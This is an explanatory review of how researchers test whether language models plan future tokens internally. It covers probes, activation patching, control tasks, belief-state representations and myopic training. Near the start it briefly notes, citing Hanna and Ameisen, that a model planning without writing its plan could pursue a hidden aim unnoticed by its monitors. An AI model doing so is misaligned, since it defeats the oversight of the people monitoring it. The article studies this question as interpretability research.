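# False evidence of planning inside neural networks: confounds, illusions and controls

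## What would count as an internal plan

An internal plan is a part of a neural network's current activity that represents a later output and helps cause it. Most of the research concerns language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts these models to predict the next token, which does not obviously require information about how a sentence will end. Yet the models write rhymed verse, working code and coherent stories. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that people plan some of their words before they speak them, and suggest that language models could have similar mechanisms.

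The alternative to planning is improvisation. A model improvising a rhyming couplet would compose the second line word by word and choose the rhyme only at the end. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected to find this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they instead reported that the rhyme word "rabbit" was already active inside the model before the second line began, and that it influenced the words leading up to it. Planning and improvisation can produce the same text, so reading the output is not enough to distinguish them. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say the distinction matters for safety because a model that plans without writing the plan down could work towards a hidden aim without the people or programs monitoring its text noticing.

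The evidence therefore has to come from inside the network, and it can mislead. Even when a network does no planning, researchers can sometimes read a later word from its internal state, or change a later word by altering that state.

### The methods, shown on one couplet

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses a couplet with the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," which a model might complete with "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The open question is whether anything in the network represented "night" before the second line began.

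Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. At every layer and every position in the text, a transformer computes a list of numbers called an activation. Qwen3-32B, one of the models Ma and Rui studied, has 64 layers, and the activation after each layer holds 5,120 numbers. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Part of each layer, called attention, copies information from earlier positions to later ones. Attention can carry information about "fright" to the line break that follows it, and then to the words of the second line. Researchers focus on the line break because it is the last position before the second line.

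A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from another network's activations. For the couplet, a researcher gathers many first lines, has the network write a second line for each, saves the activation at each line break, and trains the probe to predict the word that ended the second line. Ma and Rui's probes are linear. They compute probabilities over the whole vocabulary as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W is a matrix, and b is a vector. If the probe correctly predicts "night" more often than a stated baseline on couplets outside its training set, then "night" is decodable at the line break. The network may or may not use that information.

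Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the network once on the line ending in "fright" and once on the same line ending in "fear", saves an activation from the "fear" run, and puts it in the corresponding place in the "fright" run. In one of Ma and Rui's trials, the patched model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear" even though the word in its text was "fright". The patch replaced the layer 1 activation at the rhyme word itself. That early in the network, the activation probably holds little besides the word, so the patch is nearly the same as changing the word in the input. The result shows that the model rhymes with the word it has read. A patch at the line break would be more informative, because a line break has no sound to rhyme with.

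Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation. Maar and colleagues average the activations at the end of first lines from one rhyme family, subtract the average for another family, scale the difference by 1.5 and add it at a single position. Given a first line ending in "wing", the model Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Other researchers steer by rescaling features. These are units in an auxiliary network trained to represent activations with only a few active units, each ideally responding to one concept. Lindsey and colleagues used such features for "rabbit".

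### From decodability to planning

A claim that a network plans usually rests on a chain of four statements. For the couplet they are:

1. A probe can predict "night" from the activation at the line break.
2. That activation represents "night".
3. The network uses the representation when it writes the second line.
4. The network plans the line.

Even the claim that an activation predicts a couplet's last word depends on the choice of baseline. If a quarter of the couplets in the collection end in "night", a probe that ignores the activation and always answers "night" is right a quarter of the time. A flexible enough probe can also memorise labels, as Ma and Rui note, and its score then reflects the probe more than the network.

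Concluding that the activation represents "night" assumes that nothing simpler explains the probe's success. That is a large assumption here, because "fright" has a limited number of common rhymes. If the activation encoded only the word "fright", or just its closing sound, a probe could still predict "night" well above chance, and a trace of the line's dark mood would improve the prediction. Such an activation would represent earlier text, and the probe would succeed because the earlier words of a rhyming couplet are correlated with the later ones.

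A network can carry information that no later computation uses. Interventions such as patching can test whether the information is used, but they assume that the replaced vector changed nothing important except the representation of "night", and that it left the network in a state it could have reached on its own. Because these assumptions can fail, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, label a case "can't say" when steering turns the output into nonsense, even if the later word disappeared.

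Even if a network uses information at later positions, that does not show it planned ahead, because it may have computed the information to predict the present token. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this possibility "breadcrumbs". The features most useful for predicting the present token may happen to be the ones that later tokens need as well. The paper contrasts this with "pre-caching", in which a network computes something at one position that is irrelevant there and useful only later. Whether breadcrumbs, pre-caching or neither counts as planning depends on the definition, and the literature does not agree on one.

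### Three definitions

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, use the weakest criterion for planning. They train a probe to predict an attribute of the whole response from the activations a model computes on the prompt, before it has written anything. If the predictions are "non-trivial", they conclude that the model plans its response. The attribute must be global, meaning that the first token of the response does not determine it. They chose six: the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, the animal a story will feature, the option the model will pick in a multiple-choice question, whether its answer will be correct, and whether its stance on a factual statement will match the truth.

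This definition treats decodability as sufficient for planning, and Dong and colleagues leave to later research whether the representations influence the response. When the attribute is correctness, a probe may well predict from a hard medical question that the model will answer incorrectly, but few people would say that the model planned to.

Ma and Rui use two separate criteria. A position and layer hold a planning-compatible representation if a probe can decode the upcoming rhyme word there substantially better than at other positions. They are a causally active planning site if replacing the activation there with one from a run aimed at a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme. The distinction matters in practice because they found decodable rhymes at the line break in several models but a causally active site there in only one. The causal criterion tests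 for an effect on the final word but does not establish how the model reaches that word.

Hanna and Ameisen object that most earlier work looks for a goal inside the network but not for reasoning towards that goal. Their definition of planning requires two things. The first is forward planning, where a representation of a token or concept causes the model to output that token or concept at least two tokens later. The second is backward planning, where the same representation also causes the model to produce a context that licenses that output. The abstract of an earlier version, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, calls the definition "stringent".

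In the couplet, forward planning means that a representation of "night" at the line break helps cause the line to end in "night". Backward planning requires that representation to also help cause the words leading up to "night", for instance by making "dawn" more likely. If the model writes "dawn" because the first line was frightening, and "night" then happens to fit and rhyme, there is no backward planning, even though the finished line looks as if it was written to reach its last word.

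Related definitions follow the same pattern with different thresholds. Maar and colleagues call planning successful when the representation affects the final word and the intermediate tokens raise that word's likelihood. Nainani and colleagues suppress a feature linked to the later word and require that the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the later word changes, and the later word disappears from the output. Their test is stricter because it requires all three changes, but looser because the intermediate words only have to change, even if they suit the goal no better than the words they replaced.

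A strict definition of planning restricts the kind of process that counts, not how far ahead it reaches. Hanna and Ameisen's clearest positive case spans a single word. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model Qwen3-14B writes "an", and features for "accountant" contribute to that choice of article. The network might treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would leave nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen address this objection with a second task, in which a model reads that there were 5 dogs but 4 left and must choose between "there is" and "there are" before giving the number. The model is much less likely to treat "is 1" as a single unit.

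### Even numbers and Austin

One example Hanna and Ameisen use to distinguish the definitions is a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could likely predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

Whether the model plans under Dong and colleagues' rule depends on what counts as non-trivial. The probe easily beats random guessing, so by that baseline the model plans. But it does no better than a predictor that sees only the text, because a "4" in the text already determines the "6" and the "8". The requirement that attributes be global would exclude this example, because the opening number determines all the others. However, that requirement only governs which attributes to study. A prompt can determine an outcome as firmly as a first token can, and the rule does not exclude such cases.

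In Ma and Rui's terms, the counting model probably has no planning-compatible representation, because every position predicts future output about equally well. The causal criterion is less reliable here, since the model could meet it without planning. Suppose the model can continue counting from any even number, and a researcher replaces its activation at "4" in one run with its activation at "10" from another. The model will then presumably continue with 12, 14, 16. The patch changes every later number, although nothing in the network represented 16 when it wrote 12. The influence passed through the written numbers, each of which the model computed from the one before. Ma and Rui framed their criterion for rhymes, where this explanation is less natural, but anyone who applies it to another task has to rule out influence through the written text. The counting model fails both conditions of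 Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

The other example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it has read only as far as "Texas". A probe could find that representation, so it counts as planning under Dong and colleagues' rule. Patching in an activation from a sentence about California at "Texas" would presumably lead to "Sacramento", so the position would be a causally active site. In a similar experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt about the state containing Dallas and swapped its Texas features for California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The example also meets the condition for forward planning if removing the early "Austin" representation prevents the model from writing "Austin" later. It doesn't meet the condition for backward planning, because "is" comes next whatever the capital is, and a model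 can predict it without knowing the capital.

### The case against requiring backward planning

The Austin model may not have failed at anything. It prepared a later output in advance and used what it had prepared. It did not adapt the steps in between because they did not need to change.

Wu and colleagues built a task in which this sort of preparation measurably helps. The network reads a series of random numbers x. At each position the correct output is either the current x or, with probability p, the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding positions. The sine of the current number is therefore useless at its own position but may be useful later. Transformers with ordinary training computed it anyway. With p at 0.01, their error was 0.096, against 1.10 for networks trained without any signal from later positions to earlier ones, and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. Many readers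 would call this a modest form of planning, since the work benefits only later outputs. Hanna and Ameisen's definition excludes it because the outputs in between do not lead up to anything. The stored sine does not fit well under forward planning either, because it is an ingredient of several later outputs and not a representation of any one of them.

Their own results raise a second difficulty. Qwen3 models have roughly as many planning features for nouns that take "a" as for nouns that take "an", but removing the features hurts performance only on "an", the rarer article. So a model that represents "accountant" early meets the backward condition, but it may not when it represents "biologist" early. The preparation looks alike in both cases, but the model would have written "a" by default.

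But without the backward condition, "planning" covers almost any information that a network stores and later retrieves, and it is hard to see what the claim adds to saying that the network has a memory. The safety concern also involves the backward condition, because it is about steps chosen to serve an undisclosed end. *axes of planning in llms partial lit review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, keeps both notions under separate names. It uses "implicit planning" for saving information that might be useful later and "explicit planning" for changing present behaviour to suit a later constraint. Maar and colleagues use the same two terms for a different contrast, between plans in the activations and plans in the written output.

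The strict definition is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a plan, but it is easy to read too much into a negative result under it. Such a result is evidence against backward planning only when different endings require different earlier steps, as when the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. "The capital of Texas is" could not reveal backward planning in any network, because its wording would be the same whichever city came next.

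## Probes that learn the task themselves

Under any definition of planning, the evidence usually starts with a probe that predicts a later output. But a probe is itself a trained model, and a flexible enough one can work out the later output on its own, using information from the prompt that the network has only passed along.

In the limiting case, a probe is large enough to contain a copy of the language model it examines. If the model uses greedy decoding, always writing its most probable next token, the prompt determines the whole response. The input embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer, identify those tokens exactly. The probe could therefore run its copy of the model on the embeddings and correctly report any attribute of the response, such as its length or last word, before the network itself had computed anything.

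Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, state that if a representation loses nothing about its input, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Nobody trains a probe that large, and most probes see a single activation. But even a small probe can learn to pair "fright" with "night" once attention has copied "fright" to the couplet's line break. Before that, the input embedding at the line break is the same for every couplet, so no probe can predict anything about a particular couplet from it.

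### A more accurate probe that reveals less

Suppose a staircase light has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. A model reads both switch positions in a prompt and, several sentences later, writes "on" or "off". Suppose also that the activation at the end of the prompt contains two numbers, a and b, each equal to 1 if its switch is up and 0 if it is down, and that the model compares them only when it reaches the last word.

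A linear probe multiplies a and b by weights, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. No choice of weights classifies all four combinations correctly, and the best gets three right, which is 75% accuracy if the combinations are equally common. A probe with two hidden units can score 100% by computing max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a), which is 1 when the switches differ and 0 when they match.

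Suppose a second network compares the switches while it reads the prompt and stores the result as a third number. Both probes score 100% on this network. The linear probe's score therefore distinguishes the network that has worked out the answer from the one that has not. The hidden-layer probe also scores 100% on the first network, so its higher accuracy than the linear probe there doesn't show when that network compares the switches.

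### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed a test for a related fault, a probe that memorises labels. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A control task keeps the inputs and the set of possible labels but assigns the labels at random. Each word receives one label, drawn independently of every other word's, and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always count as an adverb and "ran" as a plural noun. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to identify each word and remember its label. Selectivity compares the two scores:

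selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent rather than transformer layers. The probes trained on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with hand-labelled grammar and 45 tags. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control version attached each word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, and used the same rule every time that word appeared. Accuracies are in per cent.

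| Probe | Tagging | Control | Selectivity | Dependency | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (bilinear for dependency) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On part-of-speech tagging, adding one hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. A probe that can learn arbitrary labels this well would probably do well on the real task even if ELMo did not represent parts of speech. The hidden-layer probe's errors also suggest that it learned part of the task itself. It often labelled singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two separate cues, one for plural endings and one for proper names,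 much as the staircase probe combined a and b.

Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on tagging from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, lowered selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

The linear probe's control accuracy of 71.2% is also high. A linear probe can fit arbitrary labels to a set of linearly independent activations, and such a set can be as large as the number of dimensions in each activation. Qwen3-32B's activations have thousands of dimensions, while a collection of couplets may contain only a few hundred different rhyme words. A linear probe used in planning research can therefore still memorise its labels.

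A control task for couplets could pair each word that ends a first line with a random word to end the second, so that "fright" always goes with "table". If the probe learns these pairings about as well as it learns real rhymes, its success on real rhymes is little evidence of what the network computed. If position in the text also predicts the label, the random labels would need to preserve that pattern.

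Control tasks can miss a probe that computes the answer itself, because it can do so without memorising much. Suppose the staircase prompts name thousands of different buildings, and the control task gives each building a random answer. The probe's two hidden units cannot store thousands of arbitrary answers, so it would score near 50% on the control task. It would still score 100% on the real task by making the comparison itself, which gives about the highest selectivity possible for a two-way question.

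### Is a probe ever too good?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that researchers should hold a probe back. They define probing as the estimation of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label T and a representation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

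where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's average loss, measured as cross-entropy, is never lower than H(T | R). Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives an estimate that cannot exceed the true mutual information, and a better probe brings the estimate closer to it. On this view researchers should use the best probe they can train, and there is no difference between a probe that learned the task and a representation that encodes it.

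Using the same framework, Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the activations of BERT, a transformer that reads whole sentences, contain exactly as much information about syntax as the raw text. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar. It also removes none if the network gives every sentence its own distinct activations, because the activations then identify the sentence.

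By the greedy-decoding argument, activations that preserve the prompt contain full information about the continuation, whether or not the network plans. If probes measure only information, there is no objection to large ones, but a high score is no longer evidence of planning. Pimentel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about syntax and recommend that researchers instead study how easily a probe can extract a property.

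Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks for giving each word a single label, which makes them unlike natural language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. A lookup table with no trained parameters solves a control task as well as anything can, by returning the label seen in training, or the most common label if the word is new. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours those that memorise poorly, and Pimentel and colleagues ask why memorisation should be penalised when it is part of knowing a language. This defence is weaker for planning claims, which concern what the network has connected, not what the probe has memorised.

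Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues also suggest that it is hard to keep probe scores from depending on how easy the information is to extract. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context. For each estimate, they trained 50 candidate probes and kept the best. In English, uncertainty about a word's tag started at 3.61 bits. The BERT probe reduced it to 0.23 bits and the fastText probe to 0.39. But BERT did better on tagging in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish its probe left 0.13 bits more uncertainty than fastText's. In theory, BERT cannot do worse, because its activation identifies the word and so contains everything the word's fixed vector does. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning to recover the word from limited data.

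### Control accuracy depends on the network

A control task is supposed to isolate what the probe can learn by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) checked this by running three probes on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The first was logistic regression, which is linear, and the second had hidden layers. The third was a series of vectors placed before the text and trained to make GPT-2 itself output the label. The accuracies below are for part-of-speech tagging, where always guessing the most common tag scores 12.58%.

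| Probe | Trained: real task | Trained: control | Selectivity | Random weights: real task | Random weights: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Of the three probes, the prefix would rank worst by selectivity on trained GPT-2 but best on the random network, from which it learns almost nothing. Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe, since the prefix's control accuracy fell from 74.48% on trained GPT-2 to 7.66% on the random network. No network contains the random labels, but networks do represent which word is which, and training may make that information easier to use.

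Hewitt and Liang's results fit this interpretation. The same linear probe reached 71.2% control accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, so it is most useful for comparing probes on the same activations.

A low score on a random network does not prove that a probe only reads out what the trained network already computes. Li and colleagues suggest that the prefix may steer a trained network into performing new tasks, and that the noise in a random network prevents this. A prefix trained to produce a couplet's last word could make the network compute a rhyme earlier than it otherwise would.

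### Splitting the data instead

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that control tasks do not suit their experiment. They probed language models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word. The models answered such questions correctly close to 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, while the probes often recovered the right count. No word or token in a probe's training data appeared in its test data, so the probe could not rely on memorised counts. The count also depends on spelling, which cannot be read from a token's ID number, and the probe was a single linear layer.

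Using different words for training and testing guards well against memorisation. Researchers studying couplets could do something similar by training a probe on some first-line rhyme words and testing it on others that lead to the same endings.

A linear probe that reads out a letter count may be computing the count itself, since a count is a sum and linear probes can add. If an activation contained a separate signal for the letter at each position in "apple", the probe could total the p's even if the network never had. Datta and colleagues conclude from a combination of methods that the models often compute the correct count and then suppress it. The probe result alone supports only the weaker claim that a linear function of the activation gives the count.

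### How easily can a probe extract the answer?

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a property encoded in a representation from one merely computable from it. A probe's accuracy does not separate the two, because it does not measure how much the probe had to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that includes this effort, description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit all the labels to someone who already has the activations.

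One way to compute it, which *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes, trains the probe as the labels arrive:

L = Σ −log₂ p(yₜ | xₜ, θₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is an activation, yₜ is its label, and θₜ₋₁ stands for the probe's parameters after training on the earlier examples. A label takes more bits to encode when the probe gave it a lower probability. A second method adds the loss of a fully trained probe to a penalty for the complexity of its parameters.

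Suppose 1,000 couplets have four equally common endings, so that encoding an ending with a blind guess takes 2 bits. At one layer, the probe guesses blindly for 50 couplets and then predicts every ending almost perfectly, for a total of about 100 bits. At another layer, it needs 600 couplets to find the pattern, and the total is about 1,200 bits. Both probes finish with the same accuracy, but the second learned far more of the task from its labels. This comparison is only meaningful if the couplets vary enough, because a probe can also learn a short list of rhyme pairs quickly.

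Voita and Titov report that description length gives more informative and stable results than standard probes, without a manual search for the right probe settings. But it provides no threshold for deciding whether the network, rather than the probe, computed the answer. Comparing two staircase switches is simple, so a probe with a hidden layer might learn to do it from few examples and achieve a short description length even if the network had not made the comparison. The description length should be shorter still if the network stores the answer directly, so the measure is better suited to comparing layers or networks than to judging one in isolation.

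Barez and colleagues advise researchers to start with simple probes, report control tasks, and be cautious when a probe succeeds only with hidden layers. But simple probes can miss information. In Hewitt and Liang's dependency task, a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9% accuracy, against 89.0% for the bilinear probe, and even the hidden-layer probes tuned for selectivity did better in one of two settings. A bilinear function apparently could not extract some of the information about sentence structure. A network could represent a future word in a similarly complicated form, so a linear probe's failure does not show that the representation is absent.

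### Comparison with an untrained network

An untrained-network baseline applies the same probe to a network of the same architecture with random weights. This network has learned nothing about language and has no plans, so the probe's score must come from the input, the architecture and the probe's own training. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the hidden-layer probe scored 47.89% on GPT-2 with random weights, nearly four times the score for always guessing the most common tag.

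The strength of this baseline depends on which parts of the network are random. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers that combine words with their context. A linear probe then reached 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the random one. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied heavily on word identity in the random network, while in the trained layer it had to use something that training had produced. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

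They also report that Zhang and Bowman (2018) found the same near-tie between trained and untrained networks. When the probes had less training data, the trained networks did clearly better. Description length captures this kind of difference, because a probe that learns from fewer examples has a shorter total description length.

A probe doing better on a trained network than on an untrained one is also weak evidence for a plan. The probe may do better only because the trained network represents the sound that ends the first line. An untrained network has neither that representation nor a plan, so the comparison can't separate the two.

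### Probes that could not find a planning horizon

Flexible probes can also produce results that are hard to interpret in the other direction. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how many tokens ahead a model's computations reach. One of their models had over 0.3 billion parameters and completed sequences from an artificial grammar almost perfectly. For each distance ahead, they trained a separate two-layer probe on the activations from every layer and position of the opening tokens.

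The probes for future tokens clearly beat random sampling only for the next token. A second set of probes predicted the model's later final-layer activations, and their errors were similar however far ahead they predicted. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call the results inconclusive. The model might have prepared little beyond the next token, the grammar might have left later tokens undetermined, or the probes might have failed to find information in such large inputs.

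They also argue that probe losses are a poor measure of shared information, because the losses depend on how much the target varies. In a discrete version of their example, X is equally likely to be any integer from 1 to 10. One target is always 0, and the other equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe predicts the first target perfectly, even though that target shares no information with X, but makes errors on the second, which shares about 1.66 bits with X. A related measure, predictive V-information, has a similar fault in a common linear setting, where multiplying the target by 10 raises the score a hundredfold without changing the shared information.

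These examples are a stronger objection to comparing raw losses across different targets than to probing itself. Pimentel and colleagues' estimate subtracts the loss from the target's uncertainty, so the constant target would score zero. In the rescaling example, the probe explains half the variance both before and after rescaling.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues instead measured mutual information without training a probe on the answer. They trained one network to compress all the activations from the opening tokens into one of 256 codes, and another to compress each later final-layer activation into one of 64. Both learned only to reconstruct activations. Counting how often the codes a and b occurred together then gave

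I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

In the grammar task, the information fell to about one-fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In another task, the model read a shuffled list of connections and wrote a route from a start to a goal. Information about later steps stayed high in this task, and on short routes the opening activations shared more information with the second intermediate stop than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, but they also note that the connections probably leave less doubt about the last stop.

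The method uses mutual information, but not as a direct measure of planning. It avoids a probe that learns the task from labels, but the limiting case still applies. A prompt that determines a route shares information with every step of it, whether the model finds the route before writing or while writing.

Another comparison partly controls for this. Each prompt contained two correct routes and a decoy of the same length that missed the goal. When the model wrote one correct route, the opening activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct route as with the decoy. The prompt listed the connections for both of these, so passing the text along would not obviously favour the correct one. On longer routes, where a model trained the same way answered correctly 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45.

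## Futures that can be predicted from the present state

A probe can avoid all of these faults and still find a plan where there is none, because the present often predicts the future. Take a sequence with two possible states, A and B, that keeps its state at each step with probability 0.9. This is a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. Let pₖ be the probability that the state k steps from now matches the present one. A match at step k + 1 happens either because the chain matched at step k and stayed, or because it differed and switched:

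pₖ₊₁ = 0.9 pₖ + 0.1 (1 − pₖ) = 0.1 + 0.8 pₖ

Since p₀ = 1, this gives

pₖ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ᵏ

A guess that the state will be the same as now is right 90% of the time one step ahead, 70% at four steps and 58% at eight.

Suppose a network learns to write such sequences. It only has to represent the current state and give that state a probability of 0.9 at the next step. It cannot have determined the state eight steps later, because that depends on random draws that have not happened yet. A probe will still predict the later state from the current activation with 58% accuracy, and with enough data the difference from 50% will be statistically significant.

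The probe's accuracy falls smoothly with distance because of the data, but a researcher might mistake the curve for a planning horizon, the distance over which the network plans. If the chain kept its state with probability 0.99 at each step, the same probe would be right about 93% of the time at eight steps, even though the network would be doing the same thing as before. Ordinary text has this persistence too. A story set in a courtroom is probably still there a paragraph later.

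### Beliefs about a hidden state

In most text, no single token reveals the state. Suppose each sentence of a story has a dark or a light mood, the mood carries over to the next sentence with probability 0.9, and the words give only partial evidence of it. This is a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose states an observer must infer from the tokens it produces. The belief state is the set of probabilities the observer assigns to the hidden states, given the tokens so far. If the observer assigns probability 0.8 to the current mood being dark, the probability of a dark mood k sentences later is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8ᵏ, or 0.62 after four sentences.

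The general version needs one matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ for each token x. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i produces x and moves to state j. Write the belief state as a row vector η, and let **1** be a column of ones. Reading the token x changes the belief to

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The denominator is the probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to one. Adding the matrices for all tokens gives a matrix T that moves the belief forward one step without reading anything. The probability of a token k steps ahead is then

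Pr(x at step k) = η Tᵏ⁻¹ T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**

Everything to the right of η is a fixed column of numbers that does not depend on the text, so the probability is a weighted sum of the current beliefs. If an activation encodes the belief state linearly, the probability of any future token, at any distance, is a linear function of that activation. A linear probe can learn the weights from its training data even if the network never multiplied anything by Tᵏ⁻¹.

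In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers encode belief states linearly. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next token of hidden Markov models they had chosen, so they could calculate the correct belief state for every input. For a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and linear regression recovered this fractal from the final layer's activations. The regression also worked on inputs left out of the fitting. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal disappeared.

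Shai and colleagues' second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The distances between belief states in the transformer's activations matched the true distances with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95. Distances between next-token predictions matched them less well, with an R² of 0.31. So the network had kept distinctions that matter only for later tokens, although it was trained only to predict the next one. Shai and colleagues argue that a network that discards such a distinction will predict worse when the distinction matters later. For this process they had to combine the activations from all layers, because no single layer contained the whole belief state.

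These networks were reading sequences that another process had produced. A probe could predict later tokens from the networks' activations, but the networks did not generate those tokens and so had nothing to plan.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found similar representations in six openly available language models, including Qwen3.5-9B. The models, which had not been trained for the task, read strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes at the best layer predicted the belief state with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. These scores are somewhat less impressive than they look, because for most of the processes shown in detail, probes also did surprisingly well on strings whose letters were independent of one another.

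Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations at the last ten positions to encode a different belief, and the model's next-token probabilities moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not produce that shift. So a representation of the present can pass a causal test as well as a probing test. The experiment does not show whether the information beyond the next-token prediction affects later tokens.

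It is less clear how far the argument applies to ordinary language. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, note that a generalised hidden Markov model can describe any distribution over sequences. But the full belief state for natural language would have far more dimensions than an activation, so a network could hold only a compressed version. In one example of compression, their transformer tracked five independent parallel processes separately, using about 10 dimensions instead of the full belief state's 242. A linear probe could still predict each process's future, but it could only approximate the probability of a combined token, because that is a product of five probabilities.

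### Breadcrumbs and pre-caching

In the two-state chain, the current state is the most useful thing to represent for predicting both the next token and the eighth, so it is an example of what Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs. The extra distinctions in the three-bit process are needed only to predict later tokens. They look more like pre-caching, although nobody tested whether later positions used them.

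A probe cannot tell the two apart, since it only finds that the information is present. Wu and colleagues compared ways of training instead. Let θᵢ be the network's parameters as used at position i, and ℓⱼ the prediction error at position j. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters using

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

Ordinary training rewards computations at one position for reducing errors at later positions. "Myopic" training removes the gradient terms that do this and keeps only those for errors at the same position. Later positions can still read earlier activations, but their errors no longer affect how the network learns to compute those activations. Any resulting loss in performance, called the myopia gap, measures how much the network gains from pre-caching.

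The random-number task described earlier, in which sin(10x) matters only for later outputs, gave a large gap. Its design also rules out the two explanations that weaken most probing results. The numbers are independent, so the present one cannot be used to predict the next. The correlation between x and sin(10x) is below 10⁻²⁰, so a linear probe could not recover the sine from x alone. Probes found no sine in the input embeddings. After the first layer they found the sine of the current number, and after the second they also found the sines of the previous ten numbers. When p was 0.01, the network still computed these sines, although about 90% were never needed because none of the next ten outputs depended on the sum.

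The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch in both ways, on 64-token passages. The average cross-entropy error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network that could not read earlier positions at all scored 5.33. Reading earlier positions therefore reduced the error by about 2.05 with ordinary training, and myopic training lost only 0.12 of that reduction. Most of what GPT-2 gains from its earlier activations seems to come from breadcrumbs.

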